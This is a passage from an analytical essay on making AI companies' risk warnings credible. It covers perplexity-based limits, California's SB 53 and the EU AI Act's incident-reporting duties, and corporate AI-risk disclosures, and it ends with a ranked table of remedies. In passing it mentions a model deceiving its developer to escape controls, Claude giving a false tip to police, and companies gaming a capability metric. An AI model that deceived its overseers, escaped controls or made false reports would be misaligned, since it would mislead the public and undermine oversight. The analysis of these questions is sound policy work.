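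They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the four words that actually come next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that, because there are four words, is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. Roughly speaking, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words each time.

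Perplexity is attractive as a limit because it is a single number that needs no human judges, and better prediction has tended to go with wider ability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

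A company near the limit could game it by no longer improving its model's text prediction and instead rewarding the model for breaking into computers or running experiments. The model would become more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed. Kaplan works for a rival that any limit would also bind, so he has an interest in which measure is used. But readers don't have to take his word for the objection, because anyone who can train a model can test whether its abilities grow while its perplexity stays about the same.

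Fixed criteria can also fail when the public misunderstands them, as the WHO found. Its official definition of a pandemic depended only on how widely a disease had spread, and the 2011 reviewers found that it had applied this correctly. But a page on its website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". When the WHO removed those words in 2009 without explanation, it looked as if it had changed its standard to suit vaccine makers. An AI company that issues a warning when it reaches a technical threshold could face the same suspicion if the public thinks the threshold means that disaster is near.

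Criteria for warning the public may be easier to agree on than criteria for stopping development. A company could promise, for example, to tell the public within a week if a model completes a named simulated attack. An outsider would have to run the same test, because otherwise the company could avoid having to warn anyone by not testing. Nobody seems to have tested whether promises like this make audiences believe the company's later warnings.

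### Legal duties to report

A company that must report an incident can't legally stay silent, so the public can infer little from its decision to speak. A duty to report also makes silence more informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company had a serious incident this year. If companies voluntarily disclose 30% of incidents, silence lowers that chance only to about 15%, but if a law raises disclosure to 90%, silence lowers it to about 2%.

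California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which in principle includes exaggerating the risk as well as playing it down. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest forecast that proved wrong would rarely violate it.

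The law defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met that description, and Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly wouldn't count at all. Reports go to the state, and the public will get only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. The law therefore moves the decision to speak publicly from the company to officials, who have interests of their own. The law may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

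The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so incident reports about them will presumably be scarce until then.

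Neither law makes ordinary companies tell the public which AI risks they face, and many disclose none. *Unmitigated?* examined annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, and from a random 100 of the next 900, for any of 24 AI risks. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000, give or take about eight points. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination but only 15% mentioned misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. These figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company at the time of sampling.

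The figures can't show which companies manage AI badly. A careful company may keep quiet to protect a competitive advantage, and a careless one may publish principles without acting on them, so customers and investors can't tell the two apart. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the researchers' other funders are in the sample. The researchers disclosed this and published their data, so readers can check the coding.

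Mandatory reporting can change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* cites research finding that after Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. But AI risk, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit of measurement.

### Corrections and a public record

*False Alarms and Near Misses* advises warning agencies to define their false alarm ratios and include them in their performance measures. Issuers of AI risk warnings could do something similar in a shared register. Each entry would give the date, the claim, a probability, a deadline and the evidence that would count as a hit or a false alarm. Someone other than the issuers should keep and score the register. It should also list dangers that an issuer looked for and didn't find, since those reassurances are better evidence of the issuer's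 honesty than its correct warnings are.

A register could expose exaggeration fairly quickly if the stated probabilities are high. Suppose a company gives ten separate warnings, each at 20%, and nothing happens. That would occur about 11% of the time if the true chance was 20%, and 60% of the time if it was 5%. At a stated 1%, nobody would learn much for decades. To limit arguments over whether precautions prevented the harm, each entry should also list in advance the signs of danger that would be visible even if people prepared well.

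Corrections need the same publicity as warnings. The 2011 reviewers criticised the WHO for failing to acknowledge that some of its critics had legitimate points, and thought this had added to the suspicion. Altman admitted that OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 was misplaced seven years after the warning. The benefit of publicising corrections may be limited, though. The tornado surveys found that people often have little idea of the official false alarm ratio where they live, even though the Weather Service keeps careful records. A register would probably reach most of the public only through the journalists, regulators and security staff who used it.

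### Which remedies have the best evidence

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside verification by auditors whom the company neither picks nor pays | A field experiment with factories in Gujarat | AI is harder to measure; no AI company has accepted this on a large scale |
| 2 | Legal duties to report | British companies cut emissions once they had to publish them | Narrow definitions; reports can stay secret |
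| 3 | Costly action | Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest | Outsiders often can't see the cost |
| 4 | A public record of warnings | Weather services can score and improve their forecasts | Few people know the record |
| 5 | Criteria fixed in advance | Mostly reasoning | Companies can game or rewrite them |
| 6 | Disclosure on its own | A few experiments with favourable conditions | Several others found that it made advisers exaggerate more |

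The top two places rest on evidence from outside AI, which concerns honesty and conduct more than belief. Nobody has shown that the public would trust an AI warning more because an independent auditor had checked it, though people would have better reason to. Making a sacrifice ranks third because experiments mostly found that speakers who do so seem less biased, with weaker effects on what people believe.

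Disclosure comes last on this list, although researchers have tested it the most, because so many of the results are discouraging. Issuers should still disclose their conflicts. The WHO's critics could never show that industry money had changed its decisions, but hiding the ties was enough to damage its credibility.
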